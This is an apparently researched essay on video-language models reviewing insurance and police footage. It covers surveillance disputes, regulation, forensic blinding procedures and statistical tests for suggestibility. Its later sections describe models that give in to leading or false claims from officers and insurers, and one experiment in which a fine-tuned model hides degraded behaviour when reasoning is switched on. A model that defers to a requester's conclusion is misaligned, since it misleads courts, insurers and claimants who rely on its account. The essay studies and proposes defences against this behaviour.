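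In a Hawaii workers' compensation case, investigators filmed a man with an ankle injury walking and pitching a baseball. Doctors who watched the tape, two of them paid by the insurer, took his normal walk as proof that he was uninjured. According to Honolulu Civil Beat (2018), the labour board preferred the view of his own doctors, who explained that he felt pain when he twisted or turned. The tape showed him walking straight ahead, so the insurer had drawn its conclusion from the wrong movement. Even a perfect AI description of that walk would not have given the insurer a reason to stop paying.

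*Butter v. Hartford Life And Accident Insurance Company et al* (2026), a more recent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, shows how a few observations can be used repeatedly in a claim. Investigators watched a former school employee drive, carry things, climb stairs and lift a lawn chair. Hartford sent the investigators' reports to four of her doctors. Two replied, and both still said she couldn't work. A doctor who later reviewed the records for Hartford noted apparent inconsistencies between her reported impairments and the surveillance, and concluded that she could work full time with some restrictions.

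Hartford also had physical therapy notes that mentioned two international trips and a garage clear-out in which she moved boxes. In January 2026 the judge refused to rule outright for either side. *Federal Judge* (2026), a Mealey's article on what appears to be the same decision, reports that the surveillance videos received "undue weight" and that the judge ordered a further review of the claim.

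The Massachusetts court also explained why the insurer's reading of a video carries so much weight. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, governs many American disability plans. If a plan gives the insurer discretion, a court upholds its decision unless it was arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of that discretion. The court must consider the conflict of interest when one company both evaluates and pays claims, but it gives the conflict little weight if the company has taken sufficient steps to keep it from affecting decisions. An insurer could therefore win even if the judge would have interpreted the footage differently.

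An insurer can also get helpful footage by continuing to film. ABA Journal's *Video Surveillance Trips Up Insurer* describes how Hartford kept watching an injured woman after finding no evidence of fraud. Partly because of this, a federal appeals court applied stricter review to the decision to end her benefits. Filming until something useful turns up has the same weakness as rerunning a request until the model gives the desired answer, especially if the file leaves out the uneventful days.

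Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves complaints about financial companies, criticised an insurer for relying solely on surveillance to stop a woman's income protection payments. She went without them for seven months. The insurer reinstated the payments after her doctor supplied evidence, and the service recommended a further £700 for the distress.

Other decisions have supported insurers. The Hawaii board found one surveilled claimant guilty of fraud, ended his benefits and fined him $8,000. *Court Finds Video Surveillance Renders Claimant's Self-Reporting Unreliable* reports that the court in *Cummings v. Hartford* accepted that footage had undermined the claimant's account of his own limits. In late 2025, the Financial Ombudsman Service found in *DRN-5510183* that Unum had fairly compared surveillance with a man's diagnoses and medical reports, and had not selected only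 the evidence that suited it. These cases can't show how often insurers misread footage, because most claimants never reach a court or an ombudsman.

Disputes over dashcam video can also involve the file itself. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5082660*, the customer worried about which of two versions of a video had informed the decision. In its *DRN 5842860*, someone had "flipped" part of the footage. A model given a mirrored clip would confuse left with right even if the request was neutral. The ombudsman in such cases considers whether the insurer acted fairly and doesn't decide who caused the crash.

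### The Lemonade dispute

Lemonade, an American insurer, asks customers to explain their claims in videos recorded in its app. In May 2021 it said on Twitter that its AI analysed these videos for signs of fraud and could detect "non-verbal cues" that other insurers missed. It also said that its chatbots collected up to 1,600 data points from a video of a customer answering 13 questions, according to Vice.

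Many readers took this to mean that software was using people's faces to judge whether they were lying. AI experts objected that systems which claim to recognise emotions are unreliable and biased. Lemonade deleted the thread within two days. In a blog post that PropertyCasualty360 (2021) quotes, Lemonade called the tweet "poorly worded" and denied using emotion recognition or letting AI decline claims automatically. Its chief financial officer told Claims Journal (2021) that the company hadn't meant to suggest it used facial expressions to detect fraud.

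The dispute doesn't establish that Lemonade refused anyone's claim because of their face or manner. Outsiders could check little, since both the boast and the denial came from the company. Even if AI never declines claims automatically, as Lemonade promised, it could still influence the person who does. A claims handler who knows that software has flagged a video for possible fraud may interpret an ordinary pause as a sign of lying.

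A video-language model could now answer "Does this customer seem honest?" fluently, perhaps mentioning a glance or a hesitation. The recording would show the glance, but it would not support a conclusion about honesty.

### Fraud, speed and consistency

Insurers have reasons to want more video and faster review. In Honest John's *AI-doctored images behind 71% surge in fraudulent insurance claims* (2026), the British insurer Admiral describes people who changed the number plate in a photograph to claim twice for the same damaged car. Another claimant reported injuries to themselves and a parent after a minor collision, but dashcam footage from Admiral's customer showed that the other car had been empty. Honest customers help pay for successful frauds through their premiums.

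The 71% increase is Admiral's own figure for the fraud it detected. Better detection could account for some of the increase, and the figure doesn't show how many honest claimants faced delays or accusations because of the same checks.

Speed helps claimants too, because a person with a damaged car or no income needs an answer quickly. In International Fleet World's *Mantis launches AI-powered ‘Collision Insights’ to revolutionise fleet accident claims*, Mantis, which sells an AI collision tool to vehicle fleets, says the tool shortens claims by 25% and cuts investigation costs by 53%, and reports winning 25% more disputed claims. These are a vendor's figures, and a higher win rate is good only if the additional wins were deserved. The WCRI (2025), an American workers' compensation research institute, accepts that AI could make claims handling more efficient but lists invented information,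 bias and a lack of human involvement as risks to injured workers.

Consistency is a stronger argument for using software. Two investigators may extract different details from the same file, perhaps because one is tired. Software can apply the same instructions to every claimant, which removes some of this variation. But if it is instructed to find activity inconsistent with an injury, its search will be one-sided for every claimant.

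### Regulation and bad faith in December 2026

In the United States, each state regulates its own insurance market. The state regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. The bulletin, NAIC (2023), states that existing law, including laws on unfair claims settlement, applies to any decision that AI makes or supports. Decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", whatever tools the insurer used.

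Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for managing AI, test their systems, check outside vendors and tell affected consumers that AI is being used. Regulators can ask for the records. By May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, and California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance (NAIC, 2026).

The bulletin covers video review, because its definition of an AI system includes any machine-based system whose output influences decisions. But it doesn't address how an insurer words a request. An insurer could follow the bulletin's testing provisions by checking a model only with neutral requests, then use leading ones in practice. The duty to tell consumers about AI also doesn't clearly include showing them the question or the discarded footage. Some of the most detailed provisions, such as the one on methods for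 detecting errors, apply only to "predictive models", which use historical data to predict outcomes. An insurer might argue that a model that describes a video is not a predictive model.

Enforcement is at an early stage. A law-firm article on Mondaq found no significant enforcement in the adopting states as of spring 2025. By August 2026, regulators were starting to include AI governance in their examinations of insurers, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that California has asked insurers how they use AI and what part vendors play, with answers due on December 30. The answers could add to what the public knows about video review.

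Insurers also risk lawsuits for bad faith, which means handling or refusing a claim unreasonably. In many states, a policyholder who proves bad faith can recover more than the unpaid benefit. An insurer that refused a claim because of an AI's answer to a leading request, without watching the rest of the footage, would give the policyholder's lawyer a good argument. In *The Legal Landscape of Modern Surveillance* (2025), Caranante warns investigators to expect questions about how a system chose what to flag, how often it raises false alarms and what audit trail it leaves.

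This threat is weaker in many disability cases because ERISA generally prevents people insured through a private employer from suing under state bad-faith law. If they sue under ERISA instead and win, they usually get the benefits they were owed or another review by the insurer, so the insurer has less to lose from a careless reading of the footage.

No published decision from 2025 or 2026 seems to concern an insurer that refused a claim because of an AI's account of a video. The best-known American lawsuit over AI and insurance denials, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, doesn't involve video. In that case, which began in 2023, patients' families challenge the use of an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the case has survived a major challenge and that the company has had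 to hand over internal information.

In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers at the firm Cohen Ziffer advise asking insurers for the data used to train their AI. In a dispute over a video, it would probably be more useful to ask for the full recording, what the insurer asked the model, and every answer the model gave. Training data might show that a model tends to favour refusing claims, but only those records would show whether the insurer asked for a refusal.

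## Review procedures that keep the requester's conclusion out

Forensic scientists have worked for almost two decades on ways to keep an expected answer from the examiner. Their main method is linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the evidence and records findings first, then receives case information in a planned order. No published study seems to have tested the full method on a video-language model. But most of its steps can be applied to one, and it is easier to keep information from a model than from a person if the product doesn't retain memory from earlier sessions.

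### Starting with the evidence

An earlier version, called sequential unmasking, dates from 2008. A fingerprint examiner who follows it marks up the crime scene print before seeing the suspect's print. After seeing it, the examiner can revise the markings without limit, as long as the file shows each change.

Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought it too permissive to allow any documented change, since such a change can still come from bias. They suggested that a laboratory cap the number of changes, or let examiners add details but not remove any. It could also ask examiners to rate their confidence in each detail before they see the suspect's print. Examiners could then revise a tentative reading fairly easily, but a change to a confident one would require a blind review by a colleague, or the laboratory could forbid it. A large number of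 tentative readings would also be an early sign that expectations could easily influence how examiners read the print.

In the Mayfield case, the first FBI examiner changed five of his seven original readings after seeing Mayfield's print. A cap of two changes would have stopped him at the third. A ban on all changes would have been too strict, because one of those five original readings was wrong. According to Dror, the FBI Laboratory later put more emphasis on working in this order, partly because of the Inspector General's findings.

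### The expanded form and the case manager

The original method suits comparisons between two items, such as a print from a crime scene and a print from a suspect, but video review often has no second item. In 2021 Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version that applies to any kind of forensic work. It orders information by three criteria: how strongly it pushes the examiner towards a conclusion (biasing power), how little its meaning depends on who reads it (objectivity), and how much the task needs it (relevance). The examiner starts with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a pathologist starts with the body.

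Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned the criteria into a worksheet. The user names a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings, and writes down how to limit any harm. High ratings mean that the examiner should receive the information late or not at all. The worksheet comes with suggested ratings, including these:

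| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| A suggestion of what the conclusion should be | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| A suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Which side hired the examiner | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, though experiments informed them, and Quigley-McBride and colleagues accept that a universal cut-off would be hard to set. Still, a request such as "Confirm that the subject reached for his waistband" clearly belongs in the third row.

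The examiner shouldn't be the person who reads the file to make these ratings, because they can't forget a confession once they have read it. Laboratories can give the job to a case manager, who sees everything and passes on only what the examiner needs for the task. Requests often include information that should be filtered out. Dror cites a study in which more than 40% of requests for fingerprint examinations included information about the suspect's criminal history. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from an American forensic statistics centre, recommends sorting the information before any of it reaches the analyst. It says the method still works when applied later, but gives no figures for this.

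### What laboratories have found

The evidence that irrelevant information biases examiners is much stronger than the evidence on how much sequential unmasking helps in real cases. Quigley-McBride and colleagues report that a growing number of laboratories use the method but few have published accounts of how they do it. In one of the more recent accounts, document examiners at Costa Rica's state laboratory combined it with training and blind proficiency tests, according to the US Department of Justice's *Costa Rica Department of Forensic Sciences Publishes Scientific Article on Mitigating Bias*.

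*Contextual information management* (Osborne and Taylor, 2018) describes a New Zealand agency's trial of blind checking for bloodstain evidence. The checker interpreted the stains without the case information or the first examiner's notes. After ten cases, there was widespread agreement that the procedure had little effect on staffing, cost or examination time, and the agency planned to make it standard. The result is encouraging on cost, but ten cases can't show whether the conclusions became more accurate.

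Blind checks turn up more disagreement than informed ones. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) describes a European study of firearms casework in which the odds that a second examiner would disagree were five times higher when that examiner didn't know the first conclusion. If informed checkers disagreed in 2% of cases, blind ones would disagree in about 9%. The difference was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status, which suggests that informed checkers were deferring to their colleagues.

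In Houston, 8 of 40 blind checks of firearms evidence produced a different conclusion from the first examiner's, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. In each case, the two examiners discussed the evidence until they agreed, without needing a third. A disagreement doesn't show which examiner was right, and a senior examiner could win the discussion because of rank rather than evidence. The laboratory should therefore keep both original conclusions.

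### The same steps with a video model

The first step is to separate the person who wants an answer from the person who writes the question. An officer or claims handler would send the request to a case manager with no stake in the result, who would keep the original wording on file and write a neutral version for the model. The case manager would also take the complete recording from the evidence store instead of a clip the requester has trimmed. The model's input would exclude incident reports, criminal records, earlier AI answers, and any file names or tags that describe the alleged event.

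The model would then describe the whole clip, with times, before anyone asks about the disputed moment. The case manager should save this description where nobody can edit it. Dror similarly advises detectives and prosecutors to watch camera recordings before they read eyewitness statements. The Rochester body-camera system described earlier already makes its first record without being asked a question.

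A general description can leave out what matters, so specific questions have to follow. Forensic scientists already use precise statements when they evaluate what someone did, rather than whose fingerprint or DNA they have. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *An activity-level evaluation by a forensic expert* (2023) explains that these statements specify the act, the person and the time. The question "Did the man's right hand touch his waistband between 0:22 and 0:24?" meets that standard, unlike "Did he act aggressively?"

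Even a precise question suggests one possible answer, so the case manager should also ask the opposite question in a separate session: "Did the man's right hand stay clear of his waistband between 0:22 and 0:24?" A model that answers "yes" to both questions is agreeing with whatever it is asked, and the case manager should disregard both answers.

The benefit is easy to estimate. As before, $C$ and $S$ are the rates at which a model accepts true and false claims. If the case manager counts an answer only when the model accepts one statement and rejects its opposite, and if the two answers are independent, the likelihood ratio is

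$$LR_{\text{pair}} = \frac{C\,(1-S)}{S\,(1-C)}.$$

In Cao and colleagues' test of the order of events, InternVL3 accepted 77% of true claims and 26% of false ones. Asking about both possible orders, and using the answer only when the model accepts exactly one, would raise the likelihood ratio from about 3 to about 9.5. About 63% of pairs would give a usable answer. Molmo2 accepted most claims whether they were true or false, so only 14% of its pairs would be usable, which would reveal the problem. These estimates assume that the two answers are independent, which is probably not true for the same clip, so the actual gain could be quite different. Pairing also doesn't correct ordinary errors, such as a model mistaking a shadow for a hand and consistently reporting a reach.

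Insurers could pair their searches in the same way. Someone who asks for activity inconsistent with a claimant's restrictions should also ask for activity consistent with them. In the invented surveillance example, the second search would find the two stops at the railing.

Every question should offer "cannot be determined" as an answer. Without it, a model that can't see the hand has to guess, and suggestions have the most influence when the model is guessing.

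A person then has to check each claim against the footage. This person should watch the disputed part and write down what it shows before reading the AI's answer, for the same reason that firearms examiners check blind. Time references make the check quicker, but Mustafa and Husain warn that these references can also make a wrong claim look already checked. They propose checking every AI output that enters a record, but didn't measure how long this would take.

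Finally, the case manager keeps the original request, the questions, the model version, the settings, and every run, including those nobody used. Mustafa and Husain note that a person who wants to contest an AI claim needs the model version and the log, and needs to know that an AI made the claim, which part of the footage it refers to, and how often the system is wrong on similar recordings.

If the model's answer to a later question contradicts its first description, the limits on revision apply, and the case manager should keep both versions and explain the change. Forensic examiners can base these limits on their own confidence, but a model's stated confidence may be unreliable. Running the model several times and comparing its answers is a rough substitute, though the answers can agree because they share the same mistake.

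### The record for the invented clip

Suppose the officer in the invented body-camera clip asks for confirmation that the man reached for his waistband. The procedure might leave this record:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original request | "Confirm that the subject reached for his waistband" (withheld from the model) |
| Footage | Complete 40-second file, with a checksum that would reveal any later change |
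| Context given to the model | Chest-worn camera, recorded at night |
| Context withheld | Incident report and criminal record |
| Description without sound | The man's right hand leaves the frame at 0:22 and returns at 0:24 |
| Description with sound | The same, and an officer says "he's reaching" at 0:23 |
| Did the hand touch the waistband? (three runs) | Cannot be determined; cannot be determined; yes |
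| Did the hand stay clear of the waistband? (three runs) | Cannot be determined in all three |
| Human check | Watched the clip first; no frame shows the hand during the gap; rejected the one "yes" |
| Technical log | Model version, frame rate, and the full text of every question and answer |

The report would then include only what the recording shows. The officer's account would remain in the incident report, where a court can weigh it separately.

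The record also includes the run that went wrong. If the officer had used the model alone, that "yes" could have been the only answer in the file. Here, a defence lawyer can see that it was one of six answers and that the checker found nothing in the footage to support it.

The officer could still object by pointing to something in the footage, such as the man's shadow on the car door at 0:23. The case manager could turn the objection into another pair of questions and add the answers to the record.

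### Fixing the model instead

A model that resisted suggestion would need less shielding from the requester's conclusion. Zhou and colleagues used ViSE, their video sycophancy test, to test several ways of making models more resistant. The table shows the misleading susceptibility score, where lower is better, for one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, under five of the seven kinds of pressure.

| Pressure from the user | No fix | Told to re-check the video | Three key frames | Steering |
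|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong disagreement | 57.7% | 56.9% | 17.9% | 32.5% |
| Rejects the correct answer | 60.5% | 49.5% | 59.3% | 18.6% |
| Endorses a wrong answer | 30.6% | 51.5% | 28.5% | 18.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 45.3% | 51.4% | 37.3% | 14.1% |
| Misleading cue in the first request | 38.8% | 54.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Average of all seven | 44.9% | 52.8% | 30.4% | 19.5% |

The key-frame method uses a neutral prompt to select the three most relevant frames, and the model answers from those alone. Across three models, this lowered the score under strong disagreement by an average of 22.01 percentage points, the method's best result. When the user rejected a correct answer, the average reduction was only 4.54 points, and one model didn't improve. The method may help partly by spreading the model's attention more evenly, since one model had concentrated too much on the first frame.

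Selecting the frames with a neutral prompt is a small-scale version of looking at the evidence first. But three frames are far too few for most disputed footage. They can show that a hand was visible at 0:21 and 0:25, but not how it moved in between, and anyone relying on the answer would have to trust that the right frames were selected.

Steering, the adjustment to a model's internal states described earlier, was the more effective method overall, and it reduced another model, LLaVA-OneVision, to a score of zero under five kinds of pressure. However, a model that never changed its answer would also score zero. Zhou and colleagues treated willingness to accept valid corrections as outside their main scope, so the steering scores don't show whether the model resisted only false claims or stopped accepting corrections altogether. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which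 police forces and insurers don't have when they use Gemini or GPT models through an online service.

Pi and colleagues gave image models further training to resist misleading users, but the models also began to resist users who were right. In evidence review, such a model could keep a wrong description even after a defence lawyer points out the frame that disproves it. Pi and colleagues then trained models to consider whether the user was misleading or correcting them before answering. This reduced sycophancy without making the models excessively resistant to correction. They tested only images but expect similar problems with video and audio.

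The easiest fix is to tell the model to be objective, but the table shows that the effect of such an instruction depends on the model, so it should be tested before anyone relies on it. When Zhou and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to re-check its answer against the video, it became more suggestible under five of the seven kinds of pressure. They think the extra instruction may have made the model more inclined to follow instructions in general, including the misleading ones. In Tang and colleagues' test, an instruction to rely on the video helped Gemini 3 Pro a great deal but a large Qwen3-VL model only a little. Dror cites evidence that people, too, can strengthen a bias by deliberately trying to suppress it.

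These fixes could supplement the procedure but not replace it, because none of them restores footage the requester cut or answers the requester deleted.

### Objections to the procedure

A reviewer who lacks relevant context can make mistakes. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Context information when evaluating examination findings at the activity level* (2023) covers the information that matters when an expert evaluates what someone did, including people's relationships with each other and with objects and places, the history of an object, and what police officers and emergency services did at the scene. To interpret a shape at a man's waist in a video, a reviewer might need to know that he wore an insulin pump on his belt.

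The procedure allows for this, because the case manager can pass on relevant facts after the model has described the clip. Dror advises against withholding information that is highly relevant and only slightly biasing. When facts are both relevant and strongly biasing, the best option is usually to run the model with and without them and report both answers. But the case manager can misjudge what is relevant. Withholding the insulin pump could do as much damage as an officer mentioning a gun, so the record has to list what the model didn't receive.

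Body-camera sound is a special problem because the officer's interpretation is part of the evidence. A model given the full soundtrack also gets the officer saying "he's reaching." Running the clip first without sound, as in the example, keeps those words out of the first description. In Mustafa and Husain's tests, removing the audio component lowered their system's score for finding events from 63.1 to 56.5 but hardly changed the share of unsupported events (13.6% with audio and 13.9% without). This comparison is only a rough guide, because an earlier step that divided each recording into sections used the sound in both cases. A silent first pass would probably miss some events, which the second pass could add. The checker should also listen to the recording before reading the transcript, as Dror recommends for jurors. These steps don't help with tools that read only a transcript, because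 those tools have no images to describe first.

Blinding also takes time, and police and insurers mostly want AI review because they are short of it. Extra runs are a smaller burden than human checking. The systems in Mustafa and Husain's test took between 24 and 39 seconds to process a minute of footage. If a model lists 100 events in nine hours of surveillance and each takes a minute to check, a checker needs less than two hours instead of nine, but will see only what the model found. An organisation could reserve the full procedure for footage that might decide a charge, a complaint or a claim, and use a simple search for everything else.

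These procedures are harder to organise in some settings than in a laboratory. *Decision-making at the crime scene* (2026), a review of research on crime scene examination, found it unclear how the expanded method could work for investigators arriving at a scene. An officer who needs to know within minutes whether a suspect was armed can't wait for a case manager either. Even in a hurry, it would still be possible to follow the review's more modest advice and keep systematic records of what investigators were told before and during their work.

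The hardest objection to answer is that a determined requester can get round the procedure. An officer could try ten leading questions on a private account, learn which wording makes the AI report a reach, and suggest that wording to the case manager. The official log would contain none of this. A prosecutor could also pressure the case manager, who may work for the same organisation. In an insurance company, even a case manager outside the claims department works for the company that pays the claim.

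Dror's general remedy is to separate the people who investigate from those who examine the evidence, and to document every communication between them. He expects documentation alone to make people reluctant to pass on biasing information, which is plausible but untested here. Letting the other side propose questions and rerun the model on the original footage would probably be a stronger safeguard, because it doesn't depend on the requester's honesty.

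A poorly followed procedure could even do harm. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony after hearing that the expert had followed steps to reduce bias. This is reasonable if the expert did follow them. But if a police force calls its AI review blind when an officer has already tried out the questions, the label will make a weak report more persuasive.

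## How to test a system for suggestibility

A police force can measure how suggestible its video system is by giving it clips with known answers and changing only what the request implies. An insurer, an auditor or a defence expert with access to the same system could run the same test.

### Three requests for every clip

The clips should come from the same kind of camera as the casework, and about half should show the event in question. The tester sends three requests about each clip, all with the same question, such as "Did the man's right hand touch his waistband? Answer yes, no or cannot be determined." The neutral request contains only that question. The true-claim request adds a sentence in which an officer gives the right answer, and the false-claim request adds one in which the officer gives the wrong answer. Because the question stays the same, any systematic difference between the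 answers comes from the claim.

Each request needs a new session and several runs. With 200 one-minute clips, three requests per clip and five runs per request, the system processes 3,000 minutes of footage. At the speeds Mustafa and Husain measured for body-camera video, that would take about 20 to 32 hours if the runs went one after another.

If officers normally receive a written report, the tester should ask for one too. Someone then has to decide which events each report describes, without knowing which request produced it. To hide this, the tester can shuffle the reports and remove phrases that repeat the request. Mustafa and Husain's annotators likewise judged events without knowing which model had reported them, and they could mark an event as uncertain.

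The requests should also copy the wording that officers or claims handlers use. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, warns that a model may behave differently on questions that look like a test.

### Why the test needs true claims

Suppose a clip shows the man's hand staying clear of his waistband. Three invented models might answer the question like this:

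| Request | Follows the video | Says "yes" if the request contains any claim | Defers to the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | No | No | No |
| False claim: "The officer says it touched" | No | Yes | Yes |
| True claim: "The officer says it did not touch" | No | Yes | No |

Without the true claim, the test can't distinguish a model that habitually says "yes" from one that defers to the officer. With it, the first model contradicts the officer and the second agrees. The two problems need different remedies. Asking the opposite question can expose a habit of saying "yes", but a deferential model needs to review the video without seeing the officer's account.

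Some models lean towards "no" instead. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five text models on questions about legal documents. Changing English questions from a choice, such as "valid or void", to a yes-or-no form increased answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. A video model with this bias would reject many false claims that an event happened, so it could seem resistant to suggestion when it was only favouring "no". Including clips in which the event did happen exposes this bias.

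The tester should also vary who makes the claim. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers presented each written dispute with the user as one party and then as the other. This separated a preference for a position from a preference for the user. In video review, an officer could make half the claims and a defence lawyer the other half.

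True claims also show whether a system accepts valid corrections. Zhou and colleagues define a correction receptiveness score,

$$\text{CRS} = \frac{N_{I \to C}}{N_I},$$

where $N_I$ is the number of answers that are wrong at first and $N_{I \to C}$ the number of those that a true correction puts right. A high score is good only if the model also rejects false claims, because a model that accepts everything would score 100%.

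### How accuracy can hide suggestibility

Consider two invented systems with these shares of correct answers:

| Request | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 90% |
| True claim | 91% | 99% |
| False claim | 89% | 60% |

The two systems would score the same on an ordinary accuracy test, which uses neutral requests. System B could score higher in a trial with real requests. If officers' claims are right 80% of the time, B answers 91.2% of questions correctly and A answers 90.6%. But when an officer's claim is wrong, B gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, compared with 11% for A.

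*Validation and verification*, guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, tells forces not to use accuracy to assess tools that classify or retrieve information, because it is unsuitable for rare events. It recommends measuring precision (the share of reported events that are real) and recall (the share of real events that the tool reports). These measure ordinary errors better, but they would also miss suggestibility if the force tested only neutral requests.

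### Counting the changes

Call it a harmful change when a correct answer to the neutral request becomes wrong after a false claim. For each clip, the tester can use the most common answer from the five runs. Suppose there are 12 harmful changes in 200 clips, a rate of 6%. With $\hat p$ as the observed rate, $n$ as the number of clips and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

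or about 3.5% to 10.2%. The true rate for similar footage could therefore plausibly be almost twice the observed one. If the model answered only 160 of the neutral requests correctly, the misleading susceptibility score, which leaves out the other 40, would be 12/160, or 7.5%.

The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, fails when there are no harmful changes, because it gives an interval from zero to zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

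A result of zero still leaves room for a real problem. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no harmful changes in $n$ clips is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The bound is about 1% if there are no changes in 300 clips, but about 11% if there are none in 25, so a short vendor demonstration shows very little.

Some answers will change by chance. To measure this, Kaplan recommends comparing a model with itself, which here means running the neutral requests a second time. If 5 correct answers become wrong between the two neutral rounds, many of the 12 harmful changes may also be due to chance.

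The direction of the changes provides another check. Suppose 22 answers differ between the neutral and false-claim requests, with 18 moving towards the requester's claim and 4 away from it. The 18 could include the 12 harmful changes and 6 answers that went from "cannot be determined" to the false claim. If the claim had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely. The probability of a split at least this uneven would be

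$$p = 2\sum_{k=18}^{22} \binom{22}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{22} \approx 0.004.$$

This is strong evidence that the claim affected the answers, but it doesn't measure how much harm the claim did. The 6% rate and its interval are more useful for that.

Repeated runs do not count as extra clips. If runs on the same clip have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ clips with $m$ runs each provide about as much information as

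$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

separate clips. Forty clips with five runs each and a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 48 clips, not 200. The same problem arises with several clips from one incident. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency, distinguishes between performance on a test's own questions and performance on similar ones. More runs mainly help with the former. A force that wants to predict how its system will handle next month's footage needs more clips.

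Taking the most common answer can also hide a problem. If a false claim produces a wrong answer in two runs out of five, the clip counts as unchanged, but a requester who asks several times will probably get the wrong answer at least once. The tester should also report the rate of wrong answers across all runs.

### Finding clips with known answers

The known answer has to describe what the recording shows, which may be less than what happened. Even if a second camera showed where the man's hand went in the invented body-camera clip, the correct answer about the first recording would still be "cannot be determined".

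If actors perform known movements in front of the right kind of camera, the tester can be certain what happened. But *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a warning from a workshop on police AI that artificial or overly clean data can hide errors. Real footage should therefore make up much of the test. At least two people should label it independently, before reading the case file or any AI description. The tester should not discard every clip they disagree on, because suggestions are likely to have the most influence on those clips. Fingerprint research has a similar gap, since the data behind Thompson's model came only from prints that the participating examiners had already judged good enough to use.

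Ambiguous clips can still reveal suggestibility. The tester can attach a claim that the man reached, then start a new session with a claim that he did not. If the system answers that he reached in the first session and that he did not in the second, at least one answer is wrong, whatever happened. A defence expert could run this test on the disputed clip, ideally with the same model version and settings as the police. Several runs would be necessary to rule out chance. The result would be direct evidence of how suggestible the system is on that clip, but not an error rate.

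A few blank clips make a useful control because the right answer is certain. When Sethuraman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten-second black videos, it correctly declined to choose an event only 9.3% of the time.

A model may have been trained on public clips or news reports about them, so it could reject a false claim from memory. It would then seem more resistant to suggestion than it is on unpublished footage. Police forces should use unreleased recordings, prevent the developer from training on them, and replace some of them for each new test. Mustafa and Husain note that using operational footage would require either a model hosted on police premises or an approved data agreement.

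In July 2026, NIST began a programme that tests AI models on hidden data. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tasks for vision-language models include one on public safety. The programme is voluntary and starts with images, so it doesn't yet replace a test on video.

### Results by recording condition

An overall rate can conceal a serious weakness. Suppose 8 of the 12 harmful changes came from the 40 clips filmed in the dark:

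| Clips | Harmful changes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 8 of 40 | 20% | 10.5% to 34.8% |
| All others | 4 of 160 | 2.5% | 1.0% to 6.3% |
| Total | 12 of 200 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |

A court or insurer reviewing a dark clip needs the results in the first row. The tester should make similar comparisons for occlusion, audio quality and type of event, and report counts as well as percentages. Clips in which an officer describes the event aloud need a separate row, because the soundtrack already includes a claim about what happened.

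The tester should choose these groups before seeing the results. If a system is equally suggestible in all conditions and the tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A police force choosing between two products may likewise find that the difference between them is not significant.

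The type of event matters because a false report of a weapon can do much more harm than a wrong jacket colour. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend weighting errors by the harm they could cause. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the results should also include the unweighted error counts.

### Why an update voids the result

A test result applies to one version of a model with particular settings and standing instructions. Kaplan points out that providers update models without changing their names, and Mustafa and Husain warn that the online services they used could do this. An update might make the model less suggestible, but the old result can't show whether it did.

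Changing a setting can matter as much. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on mixtures of good and harmful medical advice, then tested it on other subjects. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. The experiment didn't involve video or leading requests, but it is a good reason to retest a system when someone turns reasoning down to save money. Changing the frame rate is also a reason to retest, since it changes what the model receives.

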